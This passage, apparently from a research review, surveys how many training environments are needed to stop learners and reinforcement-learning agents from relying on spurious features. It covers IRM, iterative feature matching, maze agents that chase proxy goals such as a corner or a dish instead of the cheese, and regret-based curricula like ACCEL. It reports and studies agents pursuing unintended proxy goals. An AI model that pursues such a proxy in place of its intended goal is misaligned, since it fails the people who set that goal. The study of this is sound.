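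IRM can't use this difference. With the same averages as before, it would still accept the combination "brightness plus twice the loudness". This combination has an average of 1 and a variance of 5 in the first environment, and an average of 2 and a variance of 10 in the second, so its best weight is 0.4 in both.

The two-environment result assumes that the variances of all the spurious features rise or fall together. A spurious feature with the same variance in both environments would look invariant and not be removed. With limited data, sampling error can also hide a small difference in variance, so Wang and colleagues recommend comparing many pairs of environments. In their tests on images, text and tabular data, applying the methods to features from already trained networks consistently raised accuracy on the groups of examples where the networks had done worst.

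### Iterative feature matching

Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (2021), in *Iterative Feature Matching*, replace this assumption with a less restrictive one. They use the term environment complexity for the number of training environments a method needs before its predictor uses only invariant features. This number grows linearly with d_s for IRM and roughly logarithmically for their method.

In their model, each environment has its own covariance matrix for the spurious features, which records how much each feature scatters and how the features move together. The matrix is the sum of two parts. One can be anything, even the choice of an adversary, and the other is random and drawn afresh for each environment. The invariant features have the same covariance everywhere. The method works in rounds:

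1. Divide the training environments into separate groups, one for each round.
2. In the first group, find the largest set of directions in which the covariance of the data, given the answer, is the same in all the group's environments.
3. Keep these directions and discard the others. The invariant directions always survive, because their covariance never changes.
4. Take the next group and repeat the search among the surviving directions.
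5. Stop when only as many directions remain as there are invariant features, and train an ordinary classifier on them.

A rough count shows why each round can discard half of the spurious dimensions. If 2k of them remain, it takes k² numbers to specify a k-dimensional subspace of their span. A group of three environments allows two comparisons, and each requires k(k + 1)/2 entries of a covariance matrix to agree, which makes k² + k conditions in total. There are more conditions than numbers to adjust, so with random covariances there is normally no solution, and fewer than k spurious dimensions can remain after the round.

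With 1,000 spurious dimensions, about ten rounds of halving are enough, which takes about 30 environments. Excluding every spurious direction in one step might take about 1,000 environments, because a direction in 1,000 dimensions has 999 adjustable numbers and each comparison imposes only one condition on them. Working in rounds takes fewer environments because each round keeps only the dimensions that remain, which leaves far fewer directions in which a coincidence could occur later.

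The groups have to be separate because the directions that survived the first round did so by matching in the first group, so they would match there again. A spurious direction that survived by coincidence will probably fail in a new group.

Chen and colleagues state their result as O(log d_s) environments, which omits logarithmic factors in the size of each group. Their proof needs these factors to exclude all possible coincidences at once. With them included, the total across groups grows roughly as the square of log d_s, still far slower than linearly. The proof doesn't give usable constants, so the figure of 30 environments is only an illustration.

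The table compares the methods for 1,000 spurious dimensions.

| Method | What has to differ between environments | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| IRM | The averages of the spurious features | 1,001 |
| Subspace recovery from averages, mirror-image classes | The averages of the spurious features | 1,001 |
| Subspace recovery from averages, 10 classes | The averages, in different directions for each class | 101 |
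| Iterative feature matching | The covariances, at random | About 30 by the rough count |
| Subspace recovery from variances | One variance shared by all spurious features | 2 |

A shift in the averages reveals only one new direction per environment and class, whereas a change in the covariances can affect every spurious direction at once. The fork maze showed a similar difference, needing far fewer levels when many features moved in each level than when they moved one at a time.

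Standard methods can still fail when the covariances are random. Chen and colleagues prove that with d_s environments or fewer, some spurious direction satisfies IRM's constraint, provided the averages are linearly independent. For ERM, they show that a linear classifier whose accuracy exceeds a certain threshold in every training environment will be wrong at least half the time when the spurious averages reverse. The threshold rises as the invariant features become more informative. If their average is a twentieth of the noise's standard deviation, the threshold is only 54 percent, so almost any useful classifier is affected. If the average equals the standard deviation, the threshold is 98 percent, which few classifiers reach. The ERM result therefore matters mainly for tasks where the intended feature is weak and the spurious ones are strong.

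In an experiment with three invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, Chen and colleagues trained on 3 to 15 environments with 1,000 examples each. Iterative feature matching had the highest test accuracy, even though IRM's threshold would have been 33 environments. On images of digits with an added row of noise, the original method could not work because features that match across environments need not help identify the digit. The researchers therefore trained the network to predict the label while matching features, which still required far fewer environments than ERM or IRM.

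### When no feature is guaranteed to be stable

These low counts all assume that some features have the same relation to the answer in every environment. Without that guarantee, the number of environments can be large for any method. Wang, Wu and Zhang (2024), in *Lost Domain Generalization Is a Natural Consequence of Lack of Training Domains*, prove a lower bound for this case. It concerns the excess error, which is how much more often a learner is wrong than the best possible predictor. For the least favourable collection of environments, no algorithm can guarantee an excess error below

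c × min( (m − 1)/(E h), √((m − 1)/E) )

Here E is the number of training environments, m is now the number of different inputs that can occur, and c is a constant. The minimum margin by which environments favour one answer over the other is h, which lies between 0 and 1. The bound assumes that the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs the learner can label in every possible way, is at least m and at most E. It holds even if every environment has unlimited data.

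The difficulty resembles that of an opinion poll. In the proof, the answer for each input depends on the environment, and the best prediction is the answer that holds in most environments. Suppose the answer for an input is "left" in 55 percent of all environments. In a sample of 100 environments, the majority answer will be "right" more than one time in ten, and more examples from the same 100 environments can't correct this error. When the environments are this evenly divided, halving the excess error takes four times as many environments.

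The bound depends on the desired error and the number of inputs, m, not directly on d_s. But if every combination of n yes-or-no features is a separate input, m is 2^n, and the number of environments needed grows exponentially with n. This is consistent with the logarithmic result of Chen and colleagues, because their invariant features let a learner apply what it learns from one combination to another, while the lower bound allows the right answer for each combination to be unrelated to the others.

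Wang, Wu and Zhang also trained networks on the coloured digits with up to 192 environments. Because a quarter of the labels are deliberately wrong, a network that uses only the digit's shape can be right at most 75 percent of the time. In the test environment, the colours were unrelated to the labels. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| Training environments | ERM | IRM |
|---|---|---|
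| 4 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| 8 | 71.8 | 62.8 |
| 18 | 73.0 | 70.3 |
| 48 | 73.9 | 72.2 |
| 192 | 74.4 | 72.9 |

More environments helped both methods, but ERM did better throughout. One likely reason is how the researchers chose the environments. They drew the strength of the link between colour and label uniformly from the whole range, so colour predicted the right label in about half of the environments and the wrong one in the rest. When ERM pools data from many such environments, these links nearly cancel, and colour does little to help predict the label. The researchers also left each method at its default settings, which may have hurt IRM more, since Rosenfeld and colleagues had to tune it carefully.

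Methods trained on two environments have done poorly on this task, despite the remark that two are often enough. In the version included in DomainBed, a collection of standard tests, colour again agrees with the label 80 percent of the time in one training environment and 90 percent in the other, and the test environment reverses the relation. Wang, Wu and Zhang report that the best known method did no better than random guessing under all three usual procedures for choosing a model's settings. They attribute this to the small number of environments, since none of DomainBed's seven data sets has more than six. But the linear theory predicts success with one spurious dimension and two environments, so training and tuning may have contributed as much to the failure as the number of environments.

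### From labelled data to agents

The theorems above concern a learner that predicts answers from data someone else has collected. None of them covers an agent in a maze, whose data change with its policy because its actions affect what it sees next. For example, a mouse that always runs to the corner gathers little information about the rest of the maze.

The theorems take the environments as given, but a maze designer with a flexible generator can build one in which the lamp, the dish and the hum are unrelated to the cheese. In the linear model, ERM with unlimited data from that one environment gives every spurious feature a weight of zero, however many there are. This is why coin tosses could separate 1,000 yes-or-no features from the cheese in only 17 levels. The threshold of d_s + 1 environments matters for features that the designer can't control or hasn't noticed.

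The assumption of unlimited data per environment also fails for levels. Iterative feature matching compares covariance matrices, and an estimated covariance matrix for 1,000 dimensions needs more than 1,000 examples to have full rank. The lamp usually stays in one place for a whole level, so each level gives only one example of lamp position. Thirty environments would then require more than 30,000 levels, and considerably more for accurate estimates.

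All the methods except ERM also need to know which environment each example came from. A generator that takes parameters can label every level with its environment. With Procgen's seeds, a researcher would first have to find a way to group the levels into environments.

The assumption that features are linear is the hardest to replace. An agent that sees a maze as an image has to compute the cheese's position from the pixels, and a network flexible enough to do that can also follow different rules for different inputs. Rosenfeld and colleagues use this flexibility to construct a predictor that shows how IRM can fail. They draw a ball around the average of the spurious features in each training environment, large enough to contain nearly all of that environment's examples. The predictor uses only the invariant features inside these balls and all the features outside them, as ERM would.

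With 1,000 spurious dimensions, the balls can be large enough that fewer than one training example in a trillion falls outside them. IRM's practical penalty is then close to zero, and the predictor passes any feasible test of invariance on the training data. In a new environment whose spurious averages are far from all the earlier ones, nearly every example falls outside the balls. If the spurious correlations also reverse strongly enough, the predictor is wrong more than 97 percent of the time. Adding environments prevents this only if the training environments nearly cover the range of spurious features the learner might meet later. Rosenfeld and colleagues point out that ERM would probably do just as well in that case.

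The mouse that fetches the cheese only when it is near the corner follows the same kind of rule. The proof doesn't show that a network would learn such a rule. A network that already has a working rule for the invariant features may keep using it in new environments.

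## Experiments that vary the number of correlated features

One could directly test how well the counts and theorems apply to real training by adding correlated features to a task one at a time and measuring how much more training data each one requires. Very few experiments come close to this. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied the number of copies of a single feature in one maze experiment. *Linear unit-tests for invariance discovery* (Aubin, Słowik and colleagues, 2021) varied the number of separate spurious features, but in small artificial data sets without an agent. Other studies keep the number of features fixed and change how strong or conspicuous they are.

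### Copies of the dish

In Cheese on a Dish, the mouse observes the maze as a stack of grids, called channels, each marking the position of one kind of object. One channel marks the cheese, and D identical channels mark the dish. The cheese and the dish otherwise play symmetric roles, so nothing else favours the dish. Abdel Sadek and colleagues varied D and trained agents for 200 million steps at a range of distinguishing shares.

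With one dish channel, agents were fairly robust under every training method, even when very few levels separated the cheese from the dish. Adding channels made agents trained with domain randomization much more likely to go for the dish, but made little difference to agents trained with regret-based methods.

The extra channels do not increase the number of proxies, because they always have the same values and so create no new combinations. "Go to the square marked in the third channel" leads to the same square as "go to the square marked in the fourth" in every possible level. By the counting argument, the number of levels needed should stay the same, but it rose.

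A simple linear learner shows how this can happen. Suppose the mouse scores each square by adding up the weights of the channels that mark it, and all weights start at zero. When the cheese and the dish share a square, each training update raises the single cheese weight and each of the six dish weights by 1. After ten such updates, the cheese is worth 10 and the dish 60. When the two are on different squares, each update raises the cheese weight by 1 and lowers each dish weight by 1, so the dish loses 6. It takes eight of these updates to put the cheese ahead, at 18 against 12. With a single dish channel, both objects would be worth 10 after the first ten updates, and one update with them on different squares would put the cheese ahead.

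The numbers are only illustrative, since the agent's network isn't linear and real updates shrink as performance improves. But they show that copies can make a proxy faster to learn without changing which rules the data exclude. An object that covers many pixels in a picture is probably learned faster for a similar reason.

### Adding spurious dimensions to artificial data

Aubin and colleagues designed six small problems to test methods that look for stable correlations across environments. By default, each problem has five invariant features, five spurious features and three environments with 10,000 examples each. They shuffled the spurious features between examples in the test data, so a predictor that relies on them does badly.

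The three basic problems differ in what changes between environments:

- In the regression problem, the learner predicts a number from its causes and its effects. Only the amount of noise changes.
- In the cow-and-camel problem, the background agrees with the animal in 95, 97 and 99 percent of examples. The animal's features determine the answer perfectly but are 100 times fainter than the background.
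- In the small-margin problem, the invariant features separate the two classes by a small distance. The spurious features usually separate them by a much larger one, in a direction that is different in each environment.

The other three problems use the same data after a random rotation that mixes all the features, so no single input is purely invariant or purely spurious.

Aubin and colleagues compared ordinary training (ERM) and IRM with two other methods. The AND-mask changes a weight only if the data from most environments would move it in the same direction. Inter-environmental gradient alignment (IGA) penalizes differences between environments' updates. An oracle, trained on data with shuffled spurious features, shows the lowest error a method could be expected to reach. The table gives test errors for the basic problems, averaged over the three environments, and the effect of adding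 spurious dimensions while keeping three environments.

| Problem | ERM | IRM | AND-mask | Oracle | Effect of more spurious dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regression (squared error) | 13.4 | 11.2 | 10.6 | 10.4 | None for IRM and the AND-mask |
| Cow and camel | 42% | 45% | 44% | 0% | Worse for all methods, up to five dimensions |
| Small margin | 48% | 49% | 34% | 0% | Worse for all methods |

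IGA was the least accurate method on the regression problem, where a single spurious feature was enough to make it fail.

The results for the regression and small-margin problems fit the theorems on spurious dimensions. In the regression problem, a change in the noise alters how well every effect predicts the answer, so a few environments can probably expose any number of spurious features. In the small-margin problem, each environment adds only one new direction, so three environments should be enough for only two spurious dimensions. Aubin and colleagues tested the small-margin problem with five spurious dimensions and two to ten environments. IRM and the AND-mask came close to the oracle at about six environments, the d_s + 1 threshold, but the AND-mask failed on the rotated version.

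The cow-and-camel problem is more like the experiment with the dish. Every background feature has the same average, so extra dimensions add noisy copies of one feature, grass or sand. IRM's errors in the three environments were 43, 50 and 42 percent, exactly what a predictor would get by following the shuffled background and ignoring the animal. The data contained enough information to avoid these errors, since the animal's features always predict the label correctly. But those features are faint, so a learner can use them only by giving them very large weights, which gradual training is slow to reach.

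These tests date from 2021 and did not include iterative feature matching, which in theory needs far fewer environments. They also covered only linear problems, and the researchers tried just 20 settings for each method.

### One shortcut at different strengths

*Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues, 2026) tested IRM on real text. Each test has one designated shortcut, a spurious feature that is easy to use. The results show how much the strength of a single shortcut matters, but not what happens as shortcuts accumulate.

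The researchers used DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model, to turn each text into 768 numbers, then trained only a linear classifier on these numbers. In one set of tests, they inserted a word such as "moon" or "sun" throughout a book review, depending on whether readers had found the review helpful. The word agreed with the label 70 percent of the time in one training environment, 90 percent in the other and never in the test. ERM classified 12 percent of the test reviews correctly, and IRM 67 percent. Across nine combinations of data set and type of shortcut, IRM was 7 to 58 percentage points more accurate than ERM on the test data, but 2 to 12 points less accurate on data resembling the training data.

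IRM's advantage may depend on the set-up. In the main results, IRM did better than ERM when a hidden common cause linked the shortcut to the label. But when the researchers ran a search to choose the size of IRM's penalty, ERM was always more accurate on this type of shortcut.

Grunenwald and colleagues then weakened the intended signal by adding errors to the training labels before inserting the words. The inserted word matched the noisy label as often as before, but the original text predicted it less reliably. On a news data set, ERM's test accuracy fell from 81 percent with no label errors to 31 percent with an error rate of 25 percent, while IRM's rose from 73 to 81 percent. The number of shortcuts stayed the same, so the change in ERM's accuracy came entirely from how reliable the shortcut was relative to the intended feature.

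Classifiers also relied less on a naturally occurring correlation when the intended task was easier. The researchers trained them to tell two professions apart from short biographies. The person's gender was the one more typical of their profession in 99 percent of examples in one environment and 80 percent in the other, and the test data reversed this relation. ERM classified 28 percent of test examples correctly for the five pairs of professions with the most similar biographies, such as attorney and paralegal, and 58 percent for the five least similar pairs, such as rapper and nurse.

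### Colour and shape as competing features

A single goal object can also have several correlated features. If the training goal is always a red cross, an agent can learn to seek red objects, crosses or both. Brown and Young studied such goals in 8-by-8 mazes, using three colours and four shapes. Of their 108 agents, 12 trained on one object each for 3 million steps. The other 96 were copies of these, trained for another 3 million steps on a red or black object. Each agent was then tested on each of the 276 pairs of objects for 100 episodes. Some pairs included a colour or shape that the agent had never seen.

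The agents preferred shape to colour on average, but their preferences varied widely with the particular colour and shape. An agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and only weakly preferred diamonds. Crosses had the most influence of all the features, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the least.

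This variation helps reconcile the study with the opposite result from Langosco and colleagues, whose mouse had trained on a yellow line but preferred a yellow gem to a red line. It chose the gem in 89 percent of trials, excluding those where it had to pass through the red line to reach the gem. One training object can't establish a general preference for colour. If Brown and Young had trained only the red-diamond agent, they would also have found a preference for colour. The line may have been a less conspicuous shape than the cross.

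Brown and Young describe the agents' preferences with a model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and its shape. Training on an object moves its value to a fixed target T and then stops. If the object's value was v before a training stage, the value of each feature f changes by

(T − v) × K(f, goal) / K(goal, goal)

Here K measures how much training on one feature or object affects the value of another. Brown and Young fitted K to the behaviour of 298 agents, including some trained with a second object in the maze that gave no reward. K for a feature's effect on its own value is 8.9 for crosses, 4.5 for red and 3.5 for diamonds, so crosses gain value fastest. The table shows the formula's results when all values start at zero and T is 1.

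| Training | Value of red | Value of diamonds | Value of crosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamond only | 0.56 | 0.44 | −0.14 |
| Red cross only | 0.33 | −0.04 | 0.67 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.25 |

An agent that has trained on the red diamond already gives the red cross a value of 0.42, mostly because it is red. Training on the red cross therefore has to add only 0.58, and part of that increase goes to red. The cross shape ends with a value of 0.25 instead of 0.67. This is lower than the diamond shape's value, even though the agent trained on the cross last.

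The trained agents behaved similarly. Those that trained on a red diamond before a red cross valued the cross shape far less, and red more, than those that trained only on the red cross. Features that appeared only in the first goal also kept much of their value after the second stage. Reversing the order of two goals often changed the outcome if they shared a feature, but had no strong effect otherwise.

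Overall, what an agent had trained on mattered more than the order of training. The model predicted the preferred object in 88 percent of clear-cut pairs. Its accuracy was 87 percent when it left out the order of the stages and 77 percent when it left out the first stage.

A designer therefore can't assume that later training on the intended goal will replace an earlier proxy. If the proxy already leads to most of the reward, the agent may learn little about the features that distinguish the intended goal. However, Brown and Young trained only one agent for each sequence of goals. Every goal also had exactly one colour and one shape, so their results don't show how an agent would divide its values among ten or a hundred correlated features.

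### How an easy feature suppresses a harder one

Brown and Young compare this inhibition to gradient starvation, in which easily learned features dominate a network's updates and suppress the learning of other useful features. Gradient starvation happens because updates shrink once the network gets its training examples right.

Suppose a network is trained to choose between the two arms of the fork maze, using the usual loss for a two-way choice. The size of an update is proportional to 1/(1 + e^z), where z is the score of the correct arm minus the score of the other. Before training, z is 0 and this factor is 0.5. If the network learns to follow the lamp and z rises to 5 in every level where the lamp is with the cheese, the factor falls to 0.0067, about one seventy-fifth of its starting value. Further training on these levels then barely changes the weight on the cheese, even though the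 cheese predicts the correct arm just as well as the lamp.

An exception produces a much larger update. If the lamp is in the wrong arm, z is −5 and the factor is 0.993, so one such level has as much effect as about 150 ordinary ones. This could explain why adding a few exceptions can help so much, as in CoinRun. But it makes the 10 percent thresholds in two of the maze games look even more surprising.

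Part of the explanation may be that agents learn from rewards. A classifier receives the correct answer even for an example it gets wrong, but a mouse that runs to the wrong place just receives no reward and doesn't learn where the cheese was. It has to find the cheese by chance before training can reinforce going there.

### Memorized exceptions

A network can also stop making errors on the exceptions while still relying on the proxy. It might learn to follow the lamp except in 20 mazes that it recognizes by their walls. Those 20 mazes would then produce only tiny updates, and the network would still follow the lamp in every new maze.

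This requires enough capacity to memorize the exceptions. In the cow-and-camel problem, about 900 of the 30,000 training examples have the wrong background, too many for a linear predictor with ten inputs to memorize. Aubin and colleagues point out that the chance of fitting all the training examples with spurious features alone rises rapidly with the number of features. Brown and Young's agents had 4.8 million parameters, so networks of this kind have much more capacity to memorize exceptions.

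Memorizing exceptions helps an agent only if it sees the same ones again. Domain randomization gave Abdel Sadek and colleagues' agents new levels in every round, so memorization is unlikely to explain why those agents kept their proxies. Langosco and colleagues' CoinRun agents did replay the same 2,000 exceptions, but they still became much less likely to run past the coin in new levels. A network that can memorize exceptions may therefore still learn from them. Even so, a designer who can generate new exceptions has little reason to risk repeating old ones.

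### What the counts leave out

Counting surviving proxies treats all features as equally important, even if a network learns some more easily than others, and counts identical copies as one feature. The fork maze shows how much this can matter. Suppose a linear mouse trains only on levels where every feature is in the same arm as the cheese, and it gives each input equal weight. In the test, a coin toss places each feature in an arm, copies of a feature stay together, and the mouse picks an arm at random if the scores are equal.

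| Inputs besides the cheese | Test levels with the correct choice |
|---|---|
| One feature | 75% |
| Six copies of one feature | 50% |
| Six separate features | 66% |
| 100 separate features | 54% |

Six copies of one feature mislead this mouse more than 100 separate features do. The copies all point to the wrong arm and outweigh the cheese each time, whereas separate features partly cancel out. Under the counting argument, however, the 100 separate features are the harder case. With random placement and a failure probability of 1 percent, ruling out single-feature proxies takes 7 levels for one feature, however many copies it has, and 14 levels for 100 separate features.

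Researchers could measure both effects in agents by adding copies of one object to a maze in some conditions and independent, equally conspicuous objects in others. They would keep the share of distinguishing levels the same for each object and record how many levels the agents needed before they went for the cheese. Without such an experiment, there is no evidence that the number of levels agents need grows as slowly as the logarithmic bounds.

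## Searching for levels that separate the goal from a proxy

The counts so far assume that a designer fixes the mix of training levels in advance. A training program can instead measure how the agent performs and give it more of the levels it handles badly. If the program finds the levels where a proxy fails, they can make up much of the training even though the generator rarely produces them.

Low return doesn't reliably show that an agent handles a level badly, because some levels are impossible for any agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tried methods that favour the levels with the lowest return. In Cheese in the Corner, walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18 percent of ordinary levels. With most training mixes, these impossible levels grew to about 80 percent of the program's stored levels, and the agents never learned to do well even in ordinary mazes.

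Regret is a better measure. It is the best possible return in a level minus the return the agent gets, so it is zero in an impossible maze. It is also zero when the cheese is in the corner and the mouse takes the shortest path there. If the cheese is elsewhere and the mouse misses it, its regret is the full return it could have gotten. For a mouse that otherwise navigates perfectly, the high-regret levels are exactly those that separate its proxy from the goal, and the program can find them without knowing what the proxy is.

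### The minimax-regret guarantee

Minimax expected regret turns this into a training objective. An adversary, which is a program that chooses levels, looks for the distribution of levels Λ with the highest average regret G for the current policy π. Training looks for the policy that keeps this maximum as low as possible:

minimize over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

The two mice earned the same average return when the cheese was away from the corner in 1 percent of mazes, but their worst-case regret differs by a factor of about 100. The mouse that always ran to the corner has a regret of 0.98 in its worst maze, and the mouse that wasted ten steps on the way to the cheese has a regret of 0.01 in every maze.

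Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that a policy close to the minimax optimum can't lose much by pursuing a proxy. The proof has four steps.

1. The agent observes the whole level, so some policy acts optimally in every level. The lowest possible worst-case regret is therefore 0.
2. Suppose training ends at a policy within ε of this minimum. Its average regret is then at most ε on any distribution the adversary could have chosen.
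3. The levels that the agent meets after training form one of these distributions, so its average regret there is also at most ε.
4. Its return after training is therefore within ε of the best possible.

Ordinary training with the same tolerance can produce a policy that loses nearly all the available reward once levels that distinguish the goal from a proxy become common. The minimax bound does not depend on the share of these levels, α, or on the number of proxies, so it holds however many features are correlated with the goal.

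The bound holds only if the adversary can produce every kind of level that the agent will meet later, so it doesn't cover features that the generator can't vary. The reward must also be correct in all of these levels, and the adversary must find the ones with the highest regret. If its choice falls short of the highest possible regret by up to δ, the bound weakens from ε to ε + δ. An adversary that never finds a maze with displaced cheese can fall short by almost the full return, and then the bound guarantees nothing.

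The first step of the proof also fails if the agent can't see everything that matters. Suppose one level is a fork where the cheese is hidden in one arm and no clue shows which. The best the mouse can do is toss a coin, which gives an average regret of 0.5 against an adversary that chooses the arm. Any policy that tosses a coin there and has a regret of at most 0.5 everywhere else satisfies the objective equally well, even if it loses some return on those other levels by following a proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues add a term for this loss to their bound, and point to a refined objective that could remove it.

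### Prioritized level replay

No program can check every maze, so practical methods search a sample. In prioritized level replay, which Jiang, Grefenstette and Rocktäschel (2020), in *Prioritized Level Replay*, introduced, the program keeps a list of levels the agent has already played:

1. Before each episode, it decides at random whether to use a new level or replay an old one.
2. After the episode, it gives the level a score. In the original method, the score is the average size of the agent's errors in predicting future reward.
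3. To choose a level for replay, it ranks the old levels by score and favours those near the top. In the basic version, the second level on the list gets half the weight of the first, the third gets a third, and so on.
4. It makes some of its choices by how long ago the agent last played a level, because an old score describes an earlier policy.

With 200 training levels per game, this improved performance on unseen levels in 10 of the 16 Procgen games. But prediction errors are not the same as regret, and the agent still trained on every new level, even the uninformative ones.

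*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) replaced the score with an estimate of regret and stopped updating the policy on new levels. The agent plays a new level only so that the program can score it, and learns only from replays.

The reason for discarding data comes from a theorem. If a share q of training levels comes straight from a random generator, the agent's worst-case regret at equilibrium can exceed the lowest possible value by up to 2q times the range of returns. When returns lie between 0 and 1 and half of the levels are random, the excess can be as large as 1, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Without random levels, the excess is zero. The theorem applies at a Nash equilibrium, where neither the agent nor the program choosing levels could do better by changing its strategy alone, and training may never reach one.

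### ACCEL

Prioritized replay can only select from levels that the generator happens to produce. Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design*, point out that random search gets worse as levels have more adjustable parts, because useful levels become a smaller fraction of all the possible ones. Their method, ACCEL, adds an editing step:

1. The program generates new levels, scores them and stores those with high regret, as before.
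2. The agent trains on a stored level.
3. The program makes a few random changes to that level, such as adding or removing walls.
4. The agent plays the edited level without learning from it, and the program stores it if its regret is high.

The method relies on the assumption that a small change to a level changes its regret only slightly. If so, finding one high-regret level leads to many more. If every stored maze with displaced cheese yielded one similar maze per generation, one such maze would become 4,096 after 12 generations, which is the number of levels that Abdel Sadek and colleagues stored.

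Parker-Holder and colleagues tested whether ACCEL produces competent agents, not whether those agents learn proxies. Their agents solved nearly every human-designed test maze, while agents trained with prioritized replay solved less than 80 percent.

### Estimating regret

Computing regret requires the best possible return in a level. Abdel Sadek and colleagues can calculate this exactly in small mazes. In the two cheese games, they use the shortest path to the cheese. In Keys and Chests, their program compares 21,600 possible orders of collecting keys and opening chests. They use the exact value to imitate a better estimator than anyone has for complex tasks.

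The other estimator doesn't need such knowledge. It subtracts the agent's latest average return in a level from the highest return the agent has ever achieved there. If a mouse once wanders into displaced cheese but usually misses it, the estimated regret is correctly high. If the mouse has never reached the cheese, both returns are zero, so the estimated regret is zero, just as it would be in an impossible maze. The estimator can therefore detect a proxy only if the agent sometimes succeeds in spite of it.

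Other estimates have related weaknesses. Jiang and colleagues describe positive value loss, which averages how much better things went than the agent predicted, counting worse outcomes as zero. They call it highly biased because it depends on the current policy, which may be poor. Their alternative, MaxMC, compares the predictions with the highest return achieved in the level so far. PAIRED, an earlier method, trains a second agent on the same levels and uses the difference between the two agents' returns. This would fail if both agents learned the same proxy, because they would make the same mistakes.

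These problems remain unsolved. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) still lists positive value loss and MaxMC as the typical scores for prioritized replay. *PACE* (2026) argues that scores based on the agent's predictions inherit its errors, while scores based on observed returns are noisy and take a lot of computation.

### How much search helped in the mazes

Abdel Sadek and colleagues compared random sampling with prioritized replay and ACCEL, using both estimators for each search method. In most conditions, the search methods raised the share of distinguishing levels in training well above the share in the generator's output. In Cheese in the Corner, random sampling needed about 10 percent distinguishing levels to be robust, while every search method was robust at 1 percent and some at lower shares.

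The shares understate the difference in the number of levels. The table estimates how many distinguishing levels the generator supplied in a run with 200 million training steps, assuming one new level per parallel copy of the game in each round. For each round of training, prioritized replay scored about two rounds of new levels, while ACCEL scored about one round of new levels plus one round of edited levels.

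| Method in Cheese in the Corner | Share that was enough | New levels from the generator | Distinguishing levels among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | About 10% | 1.6 million | About 156,000 |
| Prioritized replay, either estimator | 1% | 3.1 million | About 31,000 |
| ACCEL, estimated regret | 1% | 1.6 million | About 16,000 |
| ACCEL, exact regret | 0.001% | 1.6 million | About 16 |

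The most striking result is in the last row, where ACCEL with exact regret was robust in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to 0.001 percent. The edits in this experiment moved walls and the mouse's starting square but never the cheese, so all the mazes descended from one find had the cheese on the same square. About 16 finds would therefore have given the mouse at most 16 displaced cheese positions to learn from. If this estimate is right, a mouse can learn from a few cheese positions to seek cheese almost anywhere, provided it practises on them often enough.

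The other search methods failed once distinguishing levels became too rare. They found fewer of these levels to store, and the agents went back to following their proxies. Prioritized replay with estimated regret was the least robust overall.

When the generator produced no levels that separated the goal from the proxy, only one version of ACCEL succeeded. Its edits could move the cheese anywhere in the maze, or change the numbers of keys and chests, regardless of the generator's distribution. In another version, edits redrew the cheese's position from that distribution, so editing a useful maze usually put the cheese back in the corner. This version did worse than the one whose edits never moved the cheese. An editor therefore has to be able to create the missing kind of level and preserve it once found. The designer doesn't need to know the proxy in advance, but the editing tools must be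 able to move the relevant objects separately.

In Keys and Chests, ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than random sampling. The estimates were wrong because an agent rarely gets a high return by chance in levels with so few chests, so there is no record of how well it could have done. ACCEL did not favour distinguishing levels as it had in the other games. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suggest that its flexibility became a disadvantage, because biased estimates skewed its choice of levels even more than they skewed prioritized replay's. With exact regret, ACCEL worked well.

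In the two cheese games, a run took about 80 minutes with search and 40 without it. In Keys and Chests, it took about 110 minutes instead of 60. The extra time went into playing levels that the agent did not learn from. Training for longer without search would add more time. In Cheese on a Dish, 1.5 billion steps of random sampling would take about five hours, and the result was still worse than with most search methods.

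### Choosing environments that divide the possible goals

Regret identifies levels where the agent currently does badly. An observer who wants to know what goal an agent is pursuing can instead choose environments where the remaining candidate goals would lead to different behavior. Amin and Singh take this approach, and their logarithmic result shows how quickly it can work when the observer has complete control over the environments.

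One of their examples shows why a single environment is not enough. An agent in a grid always takes the shortest path to square x. It might find only x rewarding, or it might also find square y rewarding, but less so, and visit y only when it lies on a shortest path to x. Both explanations predict the same behaviour in that grid, but the observer can distinguish them by moving the walls. If the agent goes to y when y is at most 4 steps away and x is at least 11, y must be rewarding, and the distances limit how much less it can be worth than x.

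Amin and Singh propose a greedy rule for an observer who can choose only from a limited set of environments. For each environment, the observer calculates what fraction of the remaining reward functions that environment is certain to exclude, whatever the agent does. The observer then uses the environment with the largest guaranteed fraction and repeats the process.

This greedy rule can exclude nearly as many reward functions as the best possible strategy, though it may need more environments. If the best strategy excludes some volume of reward functions with n environments, the greedy rule comes within ε of that volume after at most n × ln(V/ε) environments, where V is the total volume of possible reward functions. With n at 10 and ε at a thousandth of V, that is 69 environments. The rule is too hard to compute exactly in practice, so Amin and Singh approximate it by sampling mazes and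 reward functions.

The agent in this theory has a fixed goal, whereas an agent in training changes its goal in response to the levels. But unlike regret, the greedy rule favours environments that exclude many goals at once, which matters when there are many proxies.

### From one proxy to the next

Search has an advantage over coverage when there are many features, because it only has to refute the proxies that the agent adopts. If the mouse in a fork maze with 1,000 features follows the lamp, the program needs levels with the lamp in the wrong arm, and can ignore billions of conditional proxies that the mouse has never followed. But once the mouse stops following the lamp, it may start following another proxy, such as the dish.

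How long this continues depends on what else changes in the levels that refute the lamp. If a coin toss places each feature, each such level also eliminates about half of the remaining single-feature proxies, so about ten refutations can eliminate the proxies from 1,000 features. If each level displaces only one feature, it could take 1,000 refutations. The mouse's regret is the same in both kinds of level, so ranking levels by regret doesn't favor the more informative kind.

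Refuting each proxy also takes training, and old values can persist, as they did in Brown and Young's agents. Their second training stage contained only the new goal object, so nothing penalized the old values. A level that separates the goal from the proxy does penalize pursuing the proxy, so it may remove the proxy more thoroughly.

The mouse can also return to a proxy it had abandoned. When it stops following the lamp, the levels where following the lamp fails no longer have high regret, and newly found levels may replace them in storage. If the mouse then returns to the lamp, the program has to find such levels again. At equilibrium, the adversary would keep a mixture of levels in which the mouse gained nothing by following any proxy, but a program with limited storage might switch back and forth between those levels.

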